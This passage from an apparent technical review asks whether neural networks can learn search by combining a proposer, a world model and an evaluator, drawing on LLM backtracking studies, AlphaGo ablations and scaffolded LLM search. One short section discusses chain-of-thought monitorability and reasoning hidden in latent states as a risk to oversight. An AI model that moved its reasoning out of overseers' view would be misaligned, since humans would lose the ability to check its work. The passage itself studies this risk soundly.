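The earlier payoff example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the agent gains only from a two-step lookahead, a single forward pass needs two copies of the world model, an evaluator and a selection loop. With all four parts starting at 0.01, training takes 6,666 units of time, compared with 132 for three parts. Sharing one world model between the two steps reduces this only to about 4,600, because the agent still gains nothing until the model works twice in a row.

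If a one-step lookahead already works and is rewarded, the second copy takes only about 1.3 more units, and a shared copy takes none. So a reward for shallow search does more to make search reachable than the ability to reuse a part.

When a model reasons in writing, it proposes an option by writing an attempt, evaluates it by writing a verdict, and selects by continuing from the better attempt or starting again. Ordinary text prediction already trains a model to write all of these, so later training doesn't have to build them from scratch.

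Supervised examples can teach a selection loop directly. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) describes training language models on solutions that go wrong and then backtrack. This teaches them to leave a mistaken path without encouraging them to make the mistake. A model that can undo one step can undo several by repeating this, and the resulting search needs no separate reward model.

### Backtracking before reasoning training

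Developers make reasoning models from base models, which have learned only to predict text. They use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, distillation (training a model to imitate another model's solutions), or both. Reasoning models often backtrack, abandoning one line of thought and trying another.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in one pair of models, the base model Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took reasoning traces from the distilled model, with backtracking marked, and ran the text through the base model. They then averaged the base model's activity 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted its overall average to get a direction in the hidden state.

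Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activity made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The direction worked about as well as one computed from the reasoning model itself, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues concluded that training had connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

The direction did not just raise the probability of the word "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract. It could be a sign that the current approach is failing, like the confidence signal that Jiang and colleagues found, but Ward and colleagues did not identify what it represents. They think it is one of several signals involved, and it was also active in many places where the model did not backtrack. The base model was processing text by a model that already backtracked, so the result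 shows that it could detect the situation but not that it would reach such a situation in its own writing.

### When to use an ability

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested a broader version of this idea on nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Their method had three stages:

1. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories, using patterns in the model's internal activity.
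2. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token in places where the two models disagree.
3. They let the base model write the solution. At each disagreement, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add.

This steering closed part of the accuracy gap between the two models, on average about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning and about 11% for four distilled models. The table gives some of the results on GSM8K and the harder MATH500.

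| Reasoning model | Benchmark | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (reinforcement learning) | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (reinforcement learning) | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B (distillation) | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| R1-Distill-32B (distillation) | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
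| R1-Distill-8B (distillation) | MATH500 | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers steered only about 5–12% of tokens. In two of these models, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random instead reduced this to 20–28%, and using random vectors made accuracy worse than no steering. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap in the larger model but lowered accuracy in the smaller one.

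Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities that the base model already has, while distillation installs new ones. But the steered model relies on the reasoning model throughout to decide when to steer and in which direction. A selection loop consists largely of such decisions: when to check, when to give up and what to try next. The experiment therefore supports the view that the base model already had the operations and that training added the loop. The low figure for distilled models may also be partly due to vectors that the researchers could not train well, as they acknowledge.

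For the pair that Ward and colleagues studied, in the last row of the table, steering the base model recovered almost none of the gap, even though the base model contained a direction that triggers backtracking in its distilled descendant. So a network can have a useful internal signal but lack the mechanism to use it.

### Joining skills that a model already has

Even if the operations exist separately, training still has to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can do this when it rewards only correct final answers. They invented 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. The researchers then hid the definitions, trained the model further in one of three ways, and tested it on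 combinations of functions that this later training had not used.

| Further training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Training on pairs also raised accuracy on four functions from 1% to about 15%. The other models failed mostly by ignoring or misreading the nesting. The model trained on pairs with reinforcement learning never ignored it, and most of its errors came from getting a single function wrong.

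The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models had learned the basic skills for Countdown but had no reinforcement learning on it. Accuracy on three-number puzzles was about 17% without further training, 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions, and 35% when that training included pairs of functions.

The result is relevant to whether training can reach a selection loop, because it shows that a reward for the final answer alone can join parts that earlier training built separately. Applying two functions in order is not itself a selection loop, though, because the model never has to compare alternatives.

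Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found limits to this in *Select and Improve*. They trained a model on arithmetic with disguised numbers. When its supervised examples included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. When the examples contained only the separate skills, reinforcement learning produced no improvement. They note that this result is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

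*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a likely explanation. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. Some models learned the operations separately, and some saw combined examples. All then had the same reinforcement learning on sequences of two to four operations. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

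| Training beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

Gemma was the only model to learn combinations from the separate skills. Before reinforcement learning, it had made 64 attempts at each of 2,000 training problems and solved 6 of the problems at least once, so at least 6 of its 128,000 attempts had succeeded. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. This is the same distinction as in the payoff example, between a slope of exactly zero and a tiny slope that points the right way.

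The models in the bottom row had seen G only inside combinations. Before reinforcement learning, they almost always failed when Qu asked for G alone, though they sometimes used it correctly in a full solution. Testing a part in isolation can therefore miss that it works when the model uses it with others.

Other experiments also suggest that occasional early success matters. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning on sequences of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately usually failed at problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training gave the models no reason to combine the skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026),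 a four-billion-parameter model trained on two-part problems scored 69% on three-part problems, compared with 40% for one trained without them.

A selection loop may need more than good separate operations. The network also has to combine them successfully by chance now and then, which is easier if a crude loop already helps on simple problems.

### Copied or assembled

Most base models are trained on large amounts of human text in which people try something, check it and try again, such as worked proofs, accounts of debugging and forum discussions. A language model that backtracks may therefore have copied a selection loop from this text instead of assembling one from simpler operations.

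Some evidence fits this explanation. Gandhi and colleagues, whose work Qu summarises, linked self-improvement under reinforcement learning to four habits: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards. Models that lacked these habits improved less, and further training on text rich in them led to larger gains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge. A model that had learned to solve problems both forwards and backwards improved from 47.0% to 95.7% on longer problems, mainly because it learned which method suited which kind of problem. It chose between the methods without trying both and comparing the results, so its selection was not a search.

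Gradient descent could still produce search through copying, since text prediction rewards each imitated step. But that would be little evidence of whether training can build a loop where no examples exist. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), removes this confound by training a transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar. The model first saw only single steps, each replacing a symbol with a string or the reverse. It then had to reduce long strings to one symbol. It was rewarded only for the right final symbol, and a length limit kept it from solving harder problems step by step.

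Reinforcement learning first made the single steps more reliable. From about the 5,000th iteration, the model began to merge several steps into one valid move, and by about the 12,500th, these merged moves were more common than single steps. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each.

The transformer had no human reasoning to copy, so reinforcement learning can build new procedures from simpler ones. However, it built shortcuts, which remove steps instead of comparing options. Networks that play Sokoban are better evidence about the selection loop, because they learned without human text and researchers have found planning circuits in them.

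### Reasoning that leaves no text

A loop in written reasoning is at least visible. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this visibility a unique opportunity for AI safety. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that it may be fragile if training procedures or data sources change, or even as systems grow. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how well oversight would hold up as AI becomes more capable and what could weaken it.

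If a model solved hard problems without writing out any reasoning, this would show that it can do a lot within its forward passes, but not that it searches there. It might have memorised many solutions or learned good heuristics. It might also carry out a long calculation in a fixed order without considering alternatives, as a person does when multiplying two numbers in their head.

Some models reason by repeatedly updating their hidden states instead of writing out words, so researchers can track which answer leads at each step. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three steps and a different one later led for at least three and became final. This happened on 32% of questions, and accuracy on those questions was 34% higher than on the rest. In 72% of the backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option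 closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The model switched to the correct answer in 52% of the backtracks.

The paper interprets this as error correction, and the pattern is certainly not random. But the leading option could also change if superficial similarity affected the hidden state quickly and more relevant information built up slowly. To distinguish this from search, researchers would have to find a predicted consequence for each option inside the model, change one prediction, and see whether the model's choice changed.

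## What happened when engineers combined separately trained parts

Engineers have often trained a policy and an evaluator separately, then joined them with a search procedure written by hand. Because the parts are separate, engineers can remove any one and measure how much worse the system performs.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo is the best-documented case. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe four trained components:

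- The policy network learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions. It chose the same move as the human 57% of the time.
- The rollout policy learned the same task using only small patterns of stones. It was right 24% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.
- A second policy network started as a copy of the first and improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. It won more than 80% of its games against the original.
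- The value network learned to predict who would win when the second policy network played itself. An early version trained on complete games memorised their outcomes, so the researchers generated 30 million new positions, each from a different game.

The rules of Go served as the world model.

AlphaGo combined these parts in a Monte Carlo tree search whose bonus for neglected moves also depends on the policy network. The bonus is proportional to

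P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

P is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move, and N is the move's visit count. The search therefore starts with moves that a strong human might play, and a move's bonus falls to a quarter of its initial value after three visits. When a run reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's score with the result of a quick game that the rollout policy plays to the end. After the last run, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

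Silver and colleagues held a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different parts removed. On their rating scale, a player with a 230-point lead wins about 79% of games. In the searches without the policy network, P came from a simpler policy based on patterns of stones.

| Parts in use | Rating |
|---|---|
| Search with policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
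| Search with policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Search with value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Search with value network | 1,655 |
| Policy network without search | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts | 1,457 |

The policy network was useful on its own. Without search, it was rated slightly higher than a search that evaluated positions using only rollouts. The second policy network, also without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

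Adding a part to a search raised the rating whichever other parts were present. This differs from the earlier payoff example, in which two working parts are useless without the third. But every row except one already includes a tree search and a perfect world model, so the table cannot show how useful the value network was before there was a search. The paper reports that using the value network as a critic while training the second policy network improved performance slightly, which hints that it had some use without a search.

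The ratings also don't show some of the interactions between parts. The search that used the value network and rollouts, but lacked good proposals, was rated 560 points above the policy network playing without search. Yet it won only about 52% of the games between them.

The part that performed best alone did not always work best in the search. AlphaGo played better with the policy network trained on human games than with the stronger one that had learned from self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best move. The value network, however, worked better when it was trained on the stronger policy's games.

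Speed mattered too. One larger policy network, which averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, won 69% of games against the standard network when both played without search. It won only 5% inside the search because it took more than ten times as long to evaluate a position.

AlphaGo Zero replaced the separate policy and value networks with one network that had two outputs, and it learned entirely from self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that its rating was 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion was rated 3,144 in the same tournament, so the new network without search was almost as strong as the old system with it. However, the network had learned to predict the moves its own search selected, so its rating does not show how strong it would have been if trained without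 search.

In a separate comparison, combining the policy and value networks made move prediction slightly less accurate but raised the rating by about 600 points. Part of the gain came from faster computation, but the researchers thought it mattered more that both tasks shaped the same internal representation.

### When adding search makes an agent worse

AlphaGo might suggest that search always helps once the parts are good. Chang and colleagues show that it can fail even when the world model and value function are perfect. In their example, an agent moves along a chain towards a reward at the end. At every step, one of A actions takes it forward and all the others trap it permanently. The agent searches by random shooting, with m sequences of n actions. The chance that at least one sequence avoids the trap is

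1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ.

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, the chance of sampling the right sequence is about 0.63 for sequences of three actions, 0.095 for four and 10⁻⁷ for ten. Improving the model or the value function would not help with long sequences, because the search almost never samples the right one. An agent that compared the values of the ten possible actions at each step would make no mistakes and would need only 100 evaluations for a ten-step journey.

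The example uses a very crude search. AlphaGo uses a policy network to propose better candidates and so avoid this problem. But a network that had just begun to search might well search crudely, and in this example it would do better without searching.

To see whether search can also hurt in practice, Chang and colleagues compared two agents with similar designs. TD-MPC2 learns a world model and searches with it. Before each action, it samples sequences of three actions, some at random and some from its policy. It scores each by adding the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the final state:

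r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(s₃, π(s₃)),

where π(s₃) is the action the policy would choose there. It samples new sequences near the best ones, repeats the process, and carries out the first action of the sequence it finally selects. The researchers gave exactly the same search procedure to MR.Q, which normally uses its model only to improve its features.

The table gives average scores on four sets of simulated control tasks. Gym scores are again relative to TD3, and the others are total rewards divided by 1,000. MRS.Q is the researchers' repaired version of MR.Q with search.

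| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Adding search cut MR.Q's Gym score by more than half, although its model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. Search did help MR.Q on the humanoid tasks with hands. Across 17 Gym and DeepMind Control tasks, search improved MR.Q on only one and TD-MPC2 on 12. Although TD-MPC2 was designed for search, search made it worse on the other five tasks, four of which were in Gym.

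### Why search exposes errors in the evaluator

Chang and colleagues trace the problem to overestimated values. Any procedure that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high, and the overestimate tends to grow as the search widens. Suppose every candidate is really worth 0.5 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of ten estimates will average about 0.65, and the highest of 1,000 about 0.82.

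An agent would normally correct such mistakes by trying the overrated action and seeing what happens. Search can prevent this if it chooses the agent's actions but the value function learns about a different policy. Both agents update their estimates roughly as follows:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

Search chose the action a, while π(s′) is the action the policy would take next. If search keeps choosing other actions, the agent may never find out what π(s′) leads to.

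Suppose the maze agent's value function puts going right at 0.95 when it is really worth 0.66, so its policy prefers right. Its search follows both corridors to the exit and correctly chooses left, which is worth 0.81. Because the search keeps the agent out of the right corridor, the value function's estimate of 0.95 is never corrected. Each time the agent reaches the junction, it updates the value of the square before it towards 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86, instead of the correct 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73. A later search that stops at that square will rely on the inflated value.

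The measurements fit this explanation. With search, MR.Q overestimated values in nearly every task, and search helped only on the task with the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 generally overestimated less, but it overestimated heavily on the five tasks where search hurt it. These are correlations, so the repair is better evidence. Using search to calculate the training targets would remove the mismatch, but it would require 256 times as many searches at the default settings.

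MRS.Q instead trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, both in training and when it scores the end of a candidate sequence. The ten estimates might lie between 0.78 and 0.82 for a familiar action and between 0.6 and 1.1 for an unfamiliar one. An agent that used the highest estimate would choose the unfamiliar action, but MRS.Q would choose the familiar one because 0.78 is higher than 0.6.

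With this and a few smaller changes, MRS.Q scored 1.54 on Gym. With only two value functions, its score fell by 0.63, which would leave it well below MR.Q without search. Taking the minimum also helped TD-MPC2 slightly on all four sets of tasks. The repaired search clearly helped only on the humanoid tasks. Its gain over plain MR.Q on Gym is small enough to be due to chance, and on DeepMind Control it scored a little lower than no search.

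### Where planning helps

An agent can also use search during training and then act without it. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of search during training from those of search when acting. They studied MuZero, which learns its model, policy and value function together, on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, simulated robots and Go on a small board. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is that of the full system.

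| Use of deeper search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, only one-step lookahead in training | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing what the policy and value function should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Search after training strongly improved performance only in Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Searching only two steps ahead during training was enough for the policy to perform reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Shallow search can therefore help before deep search is possible, which makes a gradual path to search more plausible.

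Hamrick and colleagues then took trained agents and replaced their tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed, even when they also replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a search of five steps tries each action once and takes the one with the highest value. It did much worse than the policy without search. The value function was inaccurate for actions that the policy rarely took, and breadth-first search considered these as much as any others.

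The same weakness affects MuZero's world model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model's predictions were less accurate for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. Without the policy's guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in a lunar-landing task and in the Atari game Breakout. With that guidance, search improved on the policy in the landing task when given enough simulations, but not in Breakout.

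The policy therefore saves the search time and also keeps it among actions that the model and evaluator can assess, because all three learned from similar experience. A network with a competent policy already has a source of such actions, so a search that grew out of that policy would have an advantage over one that considered actions indiscriminately.

### Letting search make small corrections

Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with World Models*, found a cautious way to add search to agents that learn a Q-function. Their method, QWM, trains a world model on recorded demonstrations and trains the policy and Q-function only on real experience. To choose an action, it proceeds as follows:

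1. The policy proposes several actions.
2. The world model predicts the state that each would lead to.
3. The policy proposes further actions from those states, and the process repeats to a fixed depth.
4. Each original action gets a score of ½[Q(s, a) + r + λV(s′)], where r is the predicted reward and V(s′) is the value that the search calculates for the predicted state. The number λ controls how much the later predictions count.
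5. The agent takes an action with a high score.

On simulated robot tasks such as fitting a square nut onto a peg, two agents learned faster with QWM than without it. QWM worked best when the researchers used search both to collect experience and to act in tests. With the same amount of training on four of these tasks, TD-MPC2 and another agent built around search succeeded only at the easiest, lifting an object.

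The best settings gave search little influence. A depth of two generally worked best, with λ = 0.2. These tasks give no reward until the end, so before then the final score weights the original Q-value by 0.5, the estimates one step ahead by 0.05 and those two steps ahead by 0.01. Larger values of λ made learning worse, probably because they gave more weight to errors in the model and the value function. Considering too many actions could also hurt.

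Dong and colleagues used search to collect data without the losses that Chang and colleagues saw in MR.Q. One possible reason is that QWM considers only actions its policy proposes and keeps each score close to the original Q-value. But the two groups used different agents and tasks, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

### From separate usefulness to a working search

These systems contradict the joint-requirement claim, because AlphaGo's policy network and MR.Q's model, value function and policy were all useful without search. But they raise another difficulty for learned search, because parts that work well separately can work badly together. If a network began to override a good policy with a crude search, its performance might fall, and gradient descent would then weaken the search instead of refining it.

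MR.Q's Gym score fell from 1.46 without search to 0.67 with it, then rose to 1.54 after the repair. Engineers can get past such a drop because they can keep an agent that scores worse, find out why, and change several things at once. Training that only follows local improvements cannot do this deliberately.

QWM suggests a way around the dip. Suppose a network scores each action as

(1 − w) × its existing estimate + w × the estimate from search.

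At w = 0, search has no effect. If search carries any useful information that the existing estimate lacks, a small increase in w can help, even when relying on search alone would be disastrous. Once w is above zero, training also favors improvements to the parts that search uses. This requires a network that can blend the two estimates and a crude search that is right often enough to make blending worthwhile. The experiments with QWM do not show that training would discover such a blend, because researchers wrote the formula and chose its weights.

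The same limitation applies to AlphaGo. Programmers wrote the tree, the visit counts and the rule for choosing the final move. They also made sure the parts could exchange information. The rules of Go produce a board position, which is what the value network was trained to evaluate. Inside a single network, training would have to create both the search procedure and a representation the parts could share. AlphaGo is good evidence that separately useful parts can support a powerful search, but not that gradient descent would connect them.

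### Training the parts inside a given loop

Gradient descent can at least adapt the parts to each other if researchers supply the selection loop. In *Learning to Search from Demonstration Sequences*, Mittal, Kang and Lee (2025) built a network called D-TSN around a best-first search, which always expands the most promising position found so far. One component turns an image into an internal state, another predicts the next state, and two more predict rewards and values. The search ranks each position by the predicted rewards on the way to it plus its estimated value. After a set number of expansions, it passes the best values back to the first position. Training compares the resulting Q-values with those in recorded demonstrations and adjusts all the components together.

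In one navigation task, a robot had to leave a central hall and reach a destination outside. All the agents learned from demonstrations in halls with two exits. The researchers then tested them in similar halls and in halls with only one exit, which required longer plans. The agents with search made ten expansions per decision.

| Agent | Success with two exits | Success with one exit |
|---|---|---|
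| Q-network without search | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Search with separately trained parts | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| D-TSN, with parts trained together | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Search with separately trained parts did slightly worse than no search in the familiar halls, but nearly doubled the success rate in the unfamiliar ones. So training can favour the first crude combination even if it doesn't improve performance everywhere, as long as the training tasks include enough situations where the existing policy fails. On 16 video games, the same combination scored lower than the Q-network on eight, higher on seven and equal on one. D-TSN scored higher than the combination on all 16.

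In tests with one exit, increasing the number of search expansions from 10 to 50 lowered the success rate of the separately trained parts from 86.9% to 80.4%, while D-TSN's rose from 99.3% to 99.6%. Mittal and colleagues attribute the difference to joint training, which makes the search robust to errors in the world model.

They also identified a problem with learning to select: the error that training tries to reduce can jump suddenly. If the search expands whichever position ranks highest, a tiny change in the parameters can reverse the order of two positions and produce a different tree. The slope of the error just before the jump doesn't indicate that the jump is coming. If the search always expands the same positions, a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the result.

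D-TSN avoids these jumps by choosing positions at random during training, favoring higher-ranked ones. A small change in the rankings then changes each position's probability of being chosen only slightly, and training can reduce the average error over all the trees that might result.

Most of the improvement came from training the parts to work in the loop. When the researchers removed the part of the training signal that teaches D-TSN which positions to expand, its success rate with one exit fell only from 99.3% to 97.7%, still far above the 86.9% that the separately trained parts achieved.

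## Language models as both simulator and judge in programmed search

D-TSN has a separate component for each part of the search, all trained for the task. Engineers who use a language model can often avoid building and training separate components, because one network can do every job when given different instructions. A scaffold, which is ordinary program code, sends the requests, stores the answers and determines what to request next.

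### One model in every role

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a web-browsing agent of this kind called WebDreamer. At every page, it goes through four stages:

1. The language model GPT-4o receives a screenshot and the user's request, and proposes several actions. A second request removes the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, the model describes how the page would change. To look further ahead, it proposes another action on the imagined page and predicts again.
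3. The model rates each imagined sequence as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The scaffold averages several ratings.
4. The scaffold carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the real page and starts again.

In one example, the candidates were clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. The model imagined two steps for each. "Electronics" scored highest with 0.8, so the scaffold clicked it. Three ratings of "complete" and two of "on track" would average 0.8. The model described the pages behind the other two options, but the scaffold did not open them. Imagining outcomes before acting is useful on the web, where an agent cannot undo some actions, such as placing an order.

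The selection step fits on one line:

a = arg max score(sim(o, a′)),

where o is the current page and the maximum is over the candidate actions a′. Both "sim" and "score" are requests to a language model.

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Tree search on the real pages | 26.2% | not possible | not possible |

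These are success rates on three sets of web tasks, with WebDreamer looking one step ahead. Tree search was possible only on VisualWebArena, because the researchers run its websites on their own machines and can reset a site after each attempt. Tree search took about four times as long as WebDreamer.

Most of the gain came from the predictions. When the model scored actions directly, without predicting their results, it did only slightly better than the agent without lookahead. The quality of the predictions also mattered. With a seven-billion-parameter model as the simulator, the score on VisualWebArena was 17.2%, no better than without lookahead. After Gu and colleagues trained this model on 3.1 million examples of page changes, the score rose to 21.9%.

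### Early results

GPT-4o had a lot of training beyond text prediction. By contrast, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used LLaMA-33B, a base model, in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. Their method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), runs Monte Carlo tree search over the model's own predictions. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, they compared RAP with asking the model for a plan step by step.

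| Method | Two-move puzzles | Four-move puzzles | Six-move puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, at least one of ten plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |

In one puzzle, the model first proposed putting the orange block on the red one, which met one goal but blocked the other. RAP made the same mistake in its first iterations, then found an order that met both goals.

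The scaffold helped RAP considerably in this task by listing the legal moves, keeping track of the blocks and counting how many goals each predicted state met. The model had none of this help when it wrote a plan directly. The shortest puzzles may also need little guidance, since five options at each of two moves make only 25 sequences. Six moves make 15,625, so luck cannot explain the 42%, but the goal count may explain much of that result.

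On school mathematics problems, the language model proposed a smaller question, answered it, and judged whether the question was useful. The score depended on this judgment and on how often repeated answers agreed. RAP solved 48.6% of the problems with ten iterations, compared with 29.4% for a single line of reasoning. But a majority vote among ten lines of reasoning solved 46.8%, so the search added only 1.8 percentage points over voting.

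*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. At each step, the model proposed calculations and wrote down the numbers left over. It then judged whether those numbers could still reach 24, and the search program kept the five best candidates. The search solved 74% of the puzzles, compared with 4% for a single line of reasoning. It solved 45% when the program kept only one candidate at each step.

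### Search with an equal budget

A search generates far more text than a single answer, so a fair comparison gives the alternative the same token budget. In the Game of 24, 100 separate attempts used about 6,700 tokens per puzzle, and the search used about 5,500. At least one of the 100 attempts was correct in 49% of puzzles, a figure that assumes a perfect evaluator to pick out the correct attempt. The search still solved more puzzles with fewer tokens, but it cost more, at $0.74 per puzzle against $0.47.

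Search has an advantage here because it can abandon a mistake early. About 60% of the single attempts had already failed after the first calculation. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Only one complete answer in 1,024 would be right, so the model would write about 10,000 steps for each success. A search with a perfect evaluator could discard each wrong step immediately and would need about 20 steps. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues in theory for a similar advantage from beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the best ones after every step.

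Recent experiments are less favourable to search. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on 23 sets of problems. Choosing the best of eight complete answers averaged 72.7% accuracy. Beam search reached 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, although both generated much more text.

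More computation can make search worse. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of an AlphaZero-style search fell as its budget grew, on school mathematics and in the Game of 24. They fixed this without retraining the model, mainly through sequential halving, which divides the budget among the candidates, drops the worse half and repeats. The search then reached 58.4% accuracy on the mathematics problems and 85.3% in the Game of 24.

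Small budgets cause different problems. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested two tree-search methods with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem. With 3,000 tokens and an eight-billion-parameter model, one method failed to finish any answer on 74% of MATH500 problems. The other permanently merged lines of reasoning that looked similar, so it soon ran out of options and used only about 2,000 tokens whatever its budget.

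A reasoning model complicates the comparison because it can already try alternatives and backtrack in its own text. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that models which wrote out more search won more games. Raising the effort setting of the open model GPT-OSS-120B made its search trees larger, and it won more often. The paper presents this as causal evidence, although the setting may also have changed other parts of the reasoning.

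Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared beam search, majority voting and other strategies on eight open models, some of them reasoning models. The best strategy depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget. However, *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that with beam search, a three-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as a 32-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems. Overall, these experiments show no general advantage for programmed search over alternatives with a similar compute budget.

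### How accurate the evaluator must be

The evaluator explains much of this. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate it has to be. A language model wrote programs to answer school mathematics problems or retrieve information from databases. The researchers built an evaluator that had access to the right answers, then reversed its scores at random to set its accuracy. They used it for tree search and for reranking, which scores a few complete programs and keeps the best.

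When the evaluator was 80% accurate or less, tree search did consistently worse than reranking. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform reranking. The researchers then tried real evaluators on two sets of database questions. The table gives the share answered correctly.

| Evaluator | Spider: reranking | Spider: tree search | Bird: reranking | Bird: tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
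| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 56.2% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
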